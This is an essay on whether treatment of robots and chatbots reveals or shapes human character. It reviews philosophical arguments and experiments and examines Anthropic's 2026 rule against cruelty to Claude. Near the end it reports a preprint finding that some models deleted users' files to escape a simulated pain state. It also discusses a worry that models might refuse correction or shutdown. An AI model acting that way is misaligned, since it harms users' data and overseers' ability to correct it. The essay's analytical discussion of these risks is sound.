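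One of Sparrow's two arguments concerns failed attempts. We judge attempted murder to be nearly as bad as murder, even when the attempt is incompetent. A hopeless attempt to help someone earns much less credit than a successful one, and it may make us doubt the motive, since people who care usually take the trouble to find out what would help. Beating a robot cannot hurt it and petting a robot cannot please it, so both attempts must fail, but failure reduces the blame for cruelty much less than it reduces the credit for kindness. Sparrow also thinks we have good reason to be more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice, because overlooking a vice allows the harm to continue, while a community seldom loses a virtue by overlooking it.

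Sparrow admits that, on this ground, petting a robot is still "some evidence of a kind disposition". To show that it is not virtuous at all, he appeals to Aristotle's view that every virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes knowing how the world works. Kindness aims at the welfare of creatures that can fare well or badly, and a person with practical wisdom knows that a robot is not one of them. Sparrow therefore sees an element of self-deception in devotion to a robot dog, since its owner mistakes a representation for a real dog or accepts it as a substitute. Vice does not require practical wisdom, because a cruel person can be foolish.

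Sparrow makes two exceptions. Someone who winces when a robot dog is kicked may be responding out of concern for real dogs, which he counts as evidence of kindness. Someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for an animal or a person may also act virtuously. He thought engineers were a long way from building robots that could fool people for more than a moment, but chatbots can fool people for longer in text. A customer who thanks a support agent without realising that it is a chatbot has made a reasonable mistake.

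These exceptions allow for much of the kindness that experimenters have observed. Most of the people who set Cozmo upright in front of the man who had knocked it over did so within seconds, and on Sparrow's account, such a spontaneous response can come from a kind disposition. His objection applies mainly to a settled practice like the daily walks. It also concerns whether an act is virtuous, not whether it is evidence of virtue. A child who bandages a teddy bear helps nobody, but her parents may reasonably take it as a sign that she is caring.

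### Coeckelbergh's reply

In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) disputes almost every step of Sparrow's argument and holds that kindness to robots can be a way of acquiring virtue. He first argues that even if people are quicker to condemn vice than to praise virtue, it does not follow that they should be. He thinks they ought to praise kindness more, including kindness to robots, because praise helps people become virtuous. But he does not answer the reason Sparrow gives for this habit, which is that a community loses more by overlooking vice than by overlooking virtue.

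He next objects that vice requires knowledge too. To do wrong deliberately, a person must know what would cause harm and why it is bad, and someone who does not know he is doing wrong may not be vicious. If ignorance of the robot's nature keeps a person's kindness from being a virtue, it should also keep his cruelty from being a vice.

Sparrow can accept that cruel people know some things, since he claims only that they need not judge well. But the objection exposes a weakness in how he pairs his cases. Suppose two people wrongly believe that a robot dog can suffer, and one beats it for that reason while the other comforts it. The first is cruel, and most people would call the second kind but mistaken. Now suppose that both know it feels nothing. One is pretending to be cruel and the other to be kind, and it is less obvious that only the first pretence reveals character. The asymmetry between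 cruelty and kindness looks strongest when we compare a cruel man who knows the facts with a kind woman who seems deluded.

Coeckelbergh then compares kindness to robots with pilot training. Pilots acquire real skill in a flight simulator even though they know they are not flying. He argues that someone could likewise knowingly practise kindness on a robot in order to be kind to people later. Sparrow allows that such practice might work, so here they disagree mainly about whether to call it kindness. The comparison is limited, however, because a simulator responds to mistakes as an aircraft would, whereas the owner of a robot dog that wags its tail however she treats it learns little about what a real dog needs.

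Coeckelbergh also asks how mistaken someone can be about a robot and still act virtuously toward it. A person might know that a robot is a machine but wrongly think it intelligent when someone is operating it by remote control, as most of the children who met Robovie did. If a single false belief were enough to rule out virtue, hardly anyone could be kind to animals, because most people believe something false about them. Sparrow could reply that the only belief that matters is whether the recipient can benefit. Coeckelbergh answers that a person may have a reason for kindness that does not concern the robot, such as a belief that kindness leads to more kindness. This is a good answer, because someone who thanks a chatbot to keep up her own manners is under no illusion about the chatbot, so Sparrow's charge of self-deception does not apply to her.

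Coeckelbergh finds an inconsistency in Sparrow's use of virtue ethics. The approach was attractive because it judges the person without asking what the robot is like or what the act achieves, yet Sparrow refuses to count kindness to a robot as virtuous because the robot cannot benefit. Sparrow can fairly reply that he is judging how well the person perceives who needs help, which is a fact about the person. We judge nurses in the same way, by their attention to their patients' needs.

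The remaining objections are about who decides what is real. Companies sell robots as "friends" and "companions", while critics insist that they are machines. Powerful men have often denied the real needs of women, children, people of other races and animals, so Coeckelbergh thinks we should allow that we may be wrong about robots too. If so, it can be wise to be gentle with a machine as a precaution, because one cannot rule out that it feels something.

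He goes further and questions whether anyone can know what a robot is independently of the language and social setting that shape our view of it. This claim is less convincing, and it is hard to reconcile with his own examples. People who denied the needs of women and animals were wrong because those needs existed whatever people said about them.

### A test with forty stories

Sparrow and Coeckelbergh both relied on their own intuitions about how people judge. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) tested the asymmetry by experiment in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wrote or adapted forty short stories about someone's conduct toward a robot, ten for each of the four cardinal virtues (prudence, justice, courage and temperance). After testing the stories on readers, they graded them from level 1, the least morally permissible, to level 10, the most.

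The researchers recruited American adults online and analysed answers from 146 of them. Each person read four stories from the same level, one for each virtue, and rated the main character on 24 statements, such as "Sam takes responsibility for the consequences of his actions." They then rated how permissible, right and praiseworthy the behaviour was. If people judge as Sparrow does, ratings of the character should fall steeply as treatment of the robot worsens from neutral, and rise only gently as it improves.

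Wang and colleagues published sixteen average scores for each level, and the table gives the mean of those sixteen for six of the levels.

| Level | One of the four stories | Average rating of the character (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paul knocks down his robot assistant and kicks it out into the rain | 3.1 |
| 2 | Grace trips up a cleaning robot and laughs | 3.7 |
| 5 | Eva pays little attention to a robot colleague's presentation | 5.4 |
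| 7 | Eric votes against his own robot because another performed better | 8.0 |
| 8 | Emma shares her umbrella with a delivery robot | 7.7 |
| 10 | Zoe runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's arm | 7.9 |

Characters at level 1 were rated about as far below the scale's midpoint of 5.5 as characters at level 10 were above it, so by this measure people praised about as much as they condemned. But the ratings stopped rising at about level 7, perhaps because some of the kindness beyond that point looked foolish, while they kept falling all the way down to level 1. Wang and colleagues remark that risking one's life for an inanimate object may be reckless, which is close to Sparrow's point about practical wisdom.

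Wang and colleagues plotted the ratings of the characters against the ratings of permissibility and compared seven types of curve. A cubic curve, which can bend twice, fitted best. It explained 50 to 55 per cent of the variation in the ratings of each virtue, compared with 43 to 49 per cent for a straight line. They classed the cubic as symmetrical and concluded that participants praised kind behaviour as much as they condemned cruel behaviour.

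The best-fitting curve, a cubic, does not establish that the results are symmetric around neutral treatment of a robot. Every cubic is symmetric about a central point, but that point need not fall at neutral treatment, where the asymmetry thesis needs a comparison. The quadratic curve is a better clue because it bends once, as Sparrow's thesis predicts. It explained 49.2 per cent of the variation in courage, scarcely more than the straight line's 48.9 per cent, which is modest evidence against a strong asymmetry.

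The evidence is modest partly because the measure of permissibility was poor. Researchers often check a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to related questions go together, and usually want at least 0.7. The three questions about permissibility scored 0.288. Their wording may explain the low score. Participants answered questions such as how right or wrong an action was on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so it was unclear which end meant "right". Careless or confused answers could hide a bend in the curve. The averages in the table do not use these answers, but the researchers had used the same questions to sort the stories into levels.

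The ratings of character were consistent, but the statements about four virtues, which should have formed four groups, formed only one. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants simply judged the characters as good or bad. This does little harm to a test of virtue in general, but it matters more that none of the 24 statements was about kindness or cruelty, and that several concerned ambition or self-knowledge. A scientist who treats her research subjects as disposable, as one does at level 1, could still score well for setting challenging goals.

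Many of the stories also involve harm or benefit to people. At level 3, Sam removes a robot's safety limits and a worker is injured. At level 10, Ben insists on paying for his shopping when a robot cashier malfunctions, which benefits the shop, so praise for him has nothing to do with kindness to robots. The robots in some stories also cry, express gratitude or shelter from the rain, so readers may have imagined that they had feelings. Sparrow's thesis is about machines that cannot benefit from kindness, and few of the stories are clearly about such machines.

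Reading about a burning building is also different from watching someone run into one, but Wang and colleagues point out that few researchers could afford to stage such a scene. Even a perfect experiment could test only Sparrow's impression that many people share his reaction, which these results give some reason to doubt. Sparrow also claims that we ought to judge in this way, and Coeckelbergh claims that we ought not to. A survey of what people think cannot settle that disagreement.

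### What observers conclude about the abuser

Wang asked participants to rate character, but other studies show how observers react to an attack on a robot when nobody asks them about character. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) compared reactions to identical attacks on a robot and on a man. They used a film by the studio Corridor Digital in which engineers kick and torment what looks like Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. The studio had filmed an actor as the victim and then replaced him with a computer-generated robot, and Bartneck and Keijsers obtained both versions.

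Each participant watched fourteen clips from one version of the film, with either a man or a robot as the victim. The clips ranged from insults to a shooting, and participants rated the behaviour from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required"). The researchers analysed 127 people, after removing 39 who had seen the film before or found it unrealistic. The average rating was 2.40 for abuse of the man and 2.53 for abuse of the robot, a difference well within what chance could produce. With everyone included, participants rated abuse of the robot as slightly more acceptable, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.076).

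In two further clips the victim fought back, and participants found this less acceptable from the robot (2.99) than from the man (3.74). Bartneck and Keijsers thought people might have condemned the bullying in the earlier clips either because of what it expresses about the bully, as Sparrow would say, or because they saw the robot as humanlike. They preferred the second explanation, since a dislike of abusive behaviour as such should have led participants to rate the retaliation equally too.

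That conclusion is too quick, because the robot becomes the aggressor when it fights back, and viewers may judge a violent robot by different standards from a violent man. The researchers note that films have taught people to fear robots that turn on their makers. Someone could therefore condemn the character of the bullies in the first fourteen clips and still dislike the robot's retaliation. The experiment didn't ask what viewers thought of the bullies as people.

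Some viewers volunteer such opinions. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, analysed written answers from 201 people who watched videos of a spider-like, a two-legged or a humanoid robot under attack. The number of participants, the videos and the pattern of anger match those in the 2025 experiment on the same three robots, so the two papers probably describe the same people and should not count as separate evidence. The 2026 paper scores viewers as more "progressive" if they put care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, and divides them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half.

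Viewers were asked what had gone through their minds and whether the treatment was acceptable. The questions did not mention the attackers' character, but many viewers brought it up. One of the less progressive viewers wrote, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" The paper's abstract attributes reasoning about character to the less progressive half, but the results also describe it in the more progressive half, where one person wrote that the attackers were showing their "inner bully".

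In both halves, these judgements came from viewers of the two more humanlike robots. Those who saw a person pull the legs off the spider-like robot mostly wondered about the purpose or said it was only a machine. As in the 2025 paper, the type of attack changed along with the robot. Yang and colleagues also do not say how many viewers reasoned about character, so the quotations show that the inference comes naturally to some people, but not how common it is.

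### Whether observers are right

The viewer who asked about bullying a child was making a prediction that researchers can check. The study of Twitter users by Strait and colleagues gives it some support, since abusive messages were about five times as common among people who had abused a robot's account. But on average, 85 per cent of those people's other tweets contained no abuse. The tweets also all came from Twitter, where people write quickly and rarely face the person they insult. Someone who is abusive to strangers and robots online may be patient with his children, and researchers cannot tell from his tweets whether he is.

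Keijsers and Bartneck (2018), in *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, looked for a psychological process that abuse of robots shares with abuse of people. People who mistreat others often dehumanise them, denying that they have full human minds. Keijsers and Bartneck first tried to make some participants feel powerful, because feeling powerful encourages people to dehumanise one another. They then had the participants talk to virtual robots, some more humanlike than others, and measured how abusively the participants replied.

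Feeling powerful did not make participants attribute less mind to the robot, and in the main experiment people who had been led to feel powerful abused the less humanlike robot significantly less. But participants who attributed less mind to the robot gave more aggressive replies. Keijsers and Bartneck concluded that people dehumanise robots and that, as among humans, this is associated with aggression.

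Denying that a robot has a mind is less damning than denying that a person has one, because the robot probably has none. Someone who denies that a colleague has a mind is wrong, and the error is part of what makes him cruel. If the most abusive participants were those who most firmly believed that the robot had no mind, their abuse is weaker evidence of cruelty than the same words from someone who thought it could be hurt. The abuse may also lead to the belief, because people who have just insulted a robot have a motive for deciding that it has no mind. Unlike participants who denied the robot a mind, most of the children who attacked Robovie in Osaka called it human-like.

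Neither result identifies a lasting trait. How much mind a person sees in a robot may change from one robot or day to the next. The Hexbug experiment came closer, because people who reported more compassion waited longer before striking, but it measured reluctance to obey an order rather than abuse. Bartneck and Keijsers point out that unprompted cruelty is hard to study in a laboratory, because participants want to make a good impression and few will bully a robot of their own accord. Those who smash one on instruction may only be obeying.

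### One act and a lasting character

Situationists would say that it is a mistake to look for character traits behind robot abuse. In 1999 the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that we habitually explain behaviour by character when the situation explains it better, and that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. John Doris developed a more moderate version in *Lack of Character* (2002). Both drew on experiments in social psychology, including Milgram's on obedience.

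In a well-known 1973 study, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at a Princeton seminary to walk to another building to give a talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those the researchers had told to hurry, 10 per cent stopped to help, compared with 63 per cent of those with time to spare. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May had found something similar in the 1920s when they gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child who was honest in one kind of test was only slightly more likely to be honest in another, with an average correlation of about 0.23.

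Doris allowed that people differ in "local" traits, which are stable only in narrow circumstances, so that someone might be reliably honest in exams but not about money. This fits the findings on machines well. The Twitter users could have a local trait of abusiveness online. The children in Osaka attacked Robovie mainly in groups with no adults nearby, which suggests a local trait at most.

Sparrow's thesis partly survives the situationist objection. He says that laughing while beating a robot made to look like a former partner expresses an attitude that is wrong in itself. That could be true even if the attitude lasted only an evening, though an attitude that brief would not be a vice. If situationists are right, an observer may condemn the act and still know little about how the person will behave next week.

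The main reply to situationism is that one act was never supposed to reveal a person's character. Aristotle required a virtuous person to act from a firm and settled state, and the correlation between two single acts is a poor test of that. The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that behaviour looks much more consistent when researchers average it over many occasions. If any two acts correlate at 0.23, the averages of two separate sets of ten acts correlate at about 0.75 (10 × 0.23 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.23), because averaging largely cancels out the chance influences on each act and leaves what the acts have in common.

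This helps less with predicting a single act. On the same assumptions, the average of ten past acts correlates with one new act at only about 0.4. Someone who knows that a man has been harsh on ten occasions can be fairly confident that he will be harsher than most people over the next ten, but much less confident about how he will act on any one of them.

Another reply is that experimenters may misjudge which acts reflect the same trait. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan pointed out in 2002 that a child who pockets coins left in a classroom may not think of it as stealing, so she may not be inconsistent if she refuses to cheat in an exam. Similarly, a gentle man who swears at a satnav is not acting out of character if he doesn't see it as something to be gentle with. To find out whether someone is consistently cruel, researchers would need to know what that person thinks he is doing on each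 occasion.

Chatbot users may send thousands of messages in a year, so a long record of their behavior is easy to collect. But a thousand insults to the same smart speaker in the same kitchen are closer to one situation repeated than to a thousand independent observations, and they may show only a local trait. The record is more informative if it covers different machines and circumstances, such as assistants with male and female voices, or days when the user is rested and days when he is tired. If he is also short with waiters and with his sister, the pattern is strong evidence about his character, but the insults to the speaker then add little to the evidence from how he treats people.

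## Anthropic's 2026 rule against cruelty to its models

In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, banned users from being persistently cruel to its models. It did so because the models might have interests of their own, but some people outside the company defended civility to chatbots as good for users' character.

### How people speak to chatbots

About half of American adults use chatbots and roughly one in four use them every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Many people are polite to them. In a Talker Research survey of 2,000 people on how they talk to AI and automated services, 48 per cent thought that AI deserves politeness. A further 25 per cent called themselves functional, meaning they ask their question, usually without "please" or "thanks".

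Habit is probably the most common reason for politeness. In TechRadar's *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?*, the journalist says she has always been polite to chatbots because that is how she speaks to most people. Others want better answers, and Platformer's *The scientific case for being nice to your chatbot* reports that programmers encourage their coding agents. Some people may be cautious about the future. In Talker Research's survey, 39 per cent thought that people's past behaviour toward AI would one day count in some way, though someone can believe this and still say "please" out of habit. Saying "please" to get better code, or out of prudence about a future AI, is not evidence of kindness.

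Estimates of how many people are rude to chatbots vary widely. Bitkom, a German IT industry association, found that 6 per cent of 1,005 respondents had insulted a chatbot (9 per cent of men and 3 per cent of women), according to heise online's *Men insult AI bots*. Searchable, a company with an AI platform, reported that one in three American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted one. Tidio, which sells customer-service chatbots, found that most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once, according to TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*.

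Differences in wording probably explain part of the gap. Searchable and Tidio counted people who swear without insulting anyone, such as a user who types "where the hell is my file?", and Bitkom may have left them out. The surveys also covered different populations, and firms that sell AI products benefit from the publicity of a striking figure.

A researcher at Missouri State University has estimated that 10 to 50 per cent of people's interactions with conversational agents are abusive, according to Nautilus' *Be Nice to Your Chatbot* (2026). The range is too wide to be much use. The estimate also covers interactions rather than people, so a few persistent abusers could account for many of the abusive ones.

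Tidio found that users are often polite and rude in the same conversation, which fits the framing reading. The triggers that Searchable identified also fit it. The most common were a chatbot not doing what the user asked (19 per cent), giving a wrong answer (18 per cent) and misunderstanding a request (15 per cent). An observer who saw only the minute after a wrong answer would get an inaccurate idea of the user's character.

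Searchable also analysed more than 8 million messages sent over a year. When users complained without swearing or insults, the chatbot fixed the problem in its next reply 35 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent when they swore or insulted it. Rudeness may not have caused the difference, because people probably swear most when a chatbot has already failed to solve their problem.

### From ending chats to a ban

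Anthropic took its first step on 15 August 2025, when it announced that two of its models could end conversations in its consumer chat apps. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes this as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks the model to end the chat. Anthropic instructed the models not to end a conversation when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Users can start a new conversation immediately or edit their earlier messages to continue the old one from that point.

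Anthropic gave the models' possible welfare as its main reason. It said it was "highly uncertain" whether Claude had moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. In case Claude did, Anthropic considered letting a model leave a distressing exchange a precaution with few drawbacks. Anthropic's post does not mention any effect on users' character.

Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 before release and reported that it strongly preferred to avoid harmful tasks, showed apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations. The examples Anthropic gave were requests for sexual content involving minors and for help with large-scale violence, rather than insults. Anthropic claimed only that distress is possible, and since it trains its models to refuse such requests, they might behave this way whether or not they feel anything.

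Anthropic announced the ban on 8 October 2026 in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), as one of several changes that take effect on 12 November. The clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". It comes at the end of a list that also forbids users to promote suicide, harass people or glorify cruelty to animals. TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* notes that it is the only item that protects the AI itself.

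The ban applies only in extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to Anthropic's explanation quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*. It does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in creative work, or testing and research on the models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond when asked what counts as abusive or cruel.

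Anthropic says it will enforce the ban mainly by letting Claude end conversations, which Claude can now do in the Claude.ai app and in Claude Code, a programming tool. The ban applies beyond these two products, because the policy covers everyone who sends input to Anthropic's models, including through other companies' products. Anthropic may also warn users, limit their access or close their accounts for any suspected violation of the policy. It has not said whether it would close an account for cruelty to Claude alone.

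Ordinary rudeness seems unlikely to trigger even the mildest of these measures. When the feature was new, The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reported that Claude kept talking when a reporter tried to make it end a chat. TechRadar's journalist later told Claude that she hated it, then swore at it. Claude replied that it would not "flinch or lecture".

Anthropic presented the ban as consistent with its earlier step, and Nautilus reports that the motive was again the models' possible moral status. The stated reason for the rule therefore does not depend on whether abuse reveals or damages the abuser's character.

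### Defending civility on grounds of character

Others argued from character instead. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Nautilus that abusing chatbots "would be bad for our own psychology, brutalizing for our minds". Nautilus traces this idea to Kant. Experiments offer only weak support for applying his argument about cruelty to animals to machines.

Cameron Berg, founder of the non-profit AI research institute Reciprocal, set aside whether chatbots have experiences. He said that cruelty toward "an intelligent other" might simply be a very bad social habit, and that people should not want to build "those sorts of social muscles". This is almost exactly the view that the way people treat machines shapes their character. Berg put it cautiously, and he added that being nice is very little burden on people. Threatening to close accounts is a larger burden, so a company that does it needs better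 evidence.

Berg also makes a safety argument that doesn't depend on models having moral status or on any theory of character. *The Pain Axis*, a September 2026 preprint on which he is lead author, examines how language models represent harm to themselves. Hindustan Times reports that all 25 models in the study responded to a "pain vector", a pattern inside the model that the researchers linked to pain. In some cases, models deleted a user's files or photographs, which Nautilus says they did to escape an internally simulated state of pain or abuse. The finding does not show that a user's insults would produce such a state, or that the models felt anything.

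Adnan Masood, an AI architect at the technology company UST, fears that abuse will teach later models to treat hostility as normal, because companies can train them on users' conversations. On this view, abuse shapes a kind of character in chatbots rather than in users. A company could avoid much of this problem by leaving abusive conversations out of its training data, without prohibiting abuse.

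### Objections to the rule

In September 2026, a month before the rule appeared, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and so competes with Anthropic, published an essay attacking the idea behind it. He argued that Anthropic was in effect using Claude's "constitution", a document on its character and values, to teach Claude that it might be conscious and that people might therefore owe it a duty of care. He also warned that people who believe chatbots are conscious may suffer delusions, become dependent on them or even develop psychosis.

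The new rule could encourage that belief, since a company that forbids cruelty to its product seems to imply that the product can be a victim. But most users will never break the rule, and many will never read it. Chatbots' fluent talk about themselves reaches far more people every day and probably does more to make them think chatbots are conscious. When TechRadar's journalist told two chatbots she hated them, ChatGPT replied that it was software without feelings she could hurt, while Claude said she was allowed to feel that way and that it would not retaliate or "go cold" on her.

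The second objection is that the rule could make Claude harder to control. Nautilus reports that Seth and other experts worry that the rule could become part of Claude's training data. Claude might then learn to act as though it had moral standing, and might treat some forms of human oversight as mistreatment and refuse them. Suleyman made a similar point about the constitution, writing that it "may well be impossible" to control something that believes it has rights.

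The doubtful step in this argument is the assumption that a model taught it has moral standing will resist correction. Many people think animals have moral standing and still accept that vets may restrain them, and a model could likewise learn that cruelty to it is wrong but correction is acceptable. Anthropic's rule makes roughly this distinction, since its exceptions let people test the models and push back against them. But a model might learn the ban from its training without learning the exceptions. Researchers could investigate by training two copies of a model, only one of them on documents like this rule, and comparing how readily each accepts correction or shutdown.

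Seth can consistently think that abusing chatbots is bad for us and that this rule is risky. A company could forbid abuse for the sake of users' character and say that it makes no claim about the model. Such a rule would give the model less reason to think it has standing, but it would rest on the weakly supported claim that cruelty to machines leads to cruelty to people.

### What the rule would need on each reading

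If persistent cruelty to Claude reveals a person's character, the ban could help identify people who are likely to harm others. The rule requires the cruelty to be repeated and to have no obvious innocent explanation, which makes it better evidence than a single insult. But some users may be cruel only to chatbots. Before treating such users as dangerous to people, Anthropic would need to know how often they mistreat anyone else, and nobody has published that figure. Anthropic doesn't need it to justify ending a conversation, because the user loses so little.

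Reading the rule as a way to build character assumes that cruelty to Claude makes people crueller to one another and that the rule reduces how much cruelty they practise. Ending a conversation does little to reduce it, because the user can immediately start another or switch to a different company's chatbot. The rule also leaves out the conduct that most people repeat most often. If repetition forms character, a man who swears at Claude after every mistake for ten years may do himself more damage than someone who torments it for one evening, yet his outbursts may well count as ordinary frustration.

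If the framing reading is right and users mostly lash out when a chatbot fails them, a more accurate chatbot would prevent more abuse than a ban. But the ban is also part of the setting and could itself change behaviour. Some users may become gentler once the company takes cruelty seriously. Others may enjoy provoking a chatbot more if it can end the chat, much as some of the children in Osaka attacked a robot to see how it would react. Anthropic could test this by giving the chat-ending feature to a random half of its users and comparing how the two halves behave.

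### Why the exceptions depend on purpose

The same abusive sentence can come from a novelist writing a villain, a researcher checking whether abuse makes a model unsafe, a programmer who has just lost a day's work, or someone who enjoys the thought of Claude suffering. Only the last is cruel in Sparrow's sense. If the rule were meant to judge character, it would make sense to ask what the user was doing and why.

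The exceptions fit less well with the view that cruelty to machines builds a cruel character. If habits form largely without our awareness, as Cappuccio and colleagues argue, a researcher who writes abuse all day is also practising it, and her good purpose should not protect her from becoming cruel. On this view, the exceptions are justified only if purpose affects which habit forms, so that she becomes skilled at testing models rather than cruel.

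Anthropic's own reasoning gives another reason why purpose matters. If Claude can be distressed, a researcher's abuse may distress it as much as a bully's, but the research may justify the distress. Laws on animal cruelty often work this way, forbidding unnecessary suffering while allowing some experiments, and the word "needless" has the same function in Anthropic's rule. The exception for fiction may have a different basis, because a model helping to write a brutal scene is not necessarily the target of the brutality.

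Taken literally, "no discernible purpose" would excuse too much, because someone who torments Claude for fun or to relieve anger has a purpose. Anthropic presumably means a purpose that could justify the conduct, but that requires judging which purposes are good enough, and the policy does not specify them.

Claude will make most of these judgements, usually from the text of the conversation alone. It may mistake an unidentified tester for an abuser, or believe an abuser who claims to be testing. These mistakes will matter little as long as the penalty is a closed chat that the user can replace in seconds. If Anthropic ever suspends accounts for cruelty to Claude, it will need a more reliable way to tell why someone was cruel.
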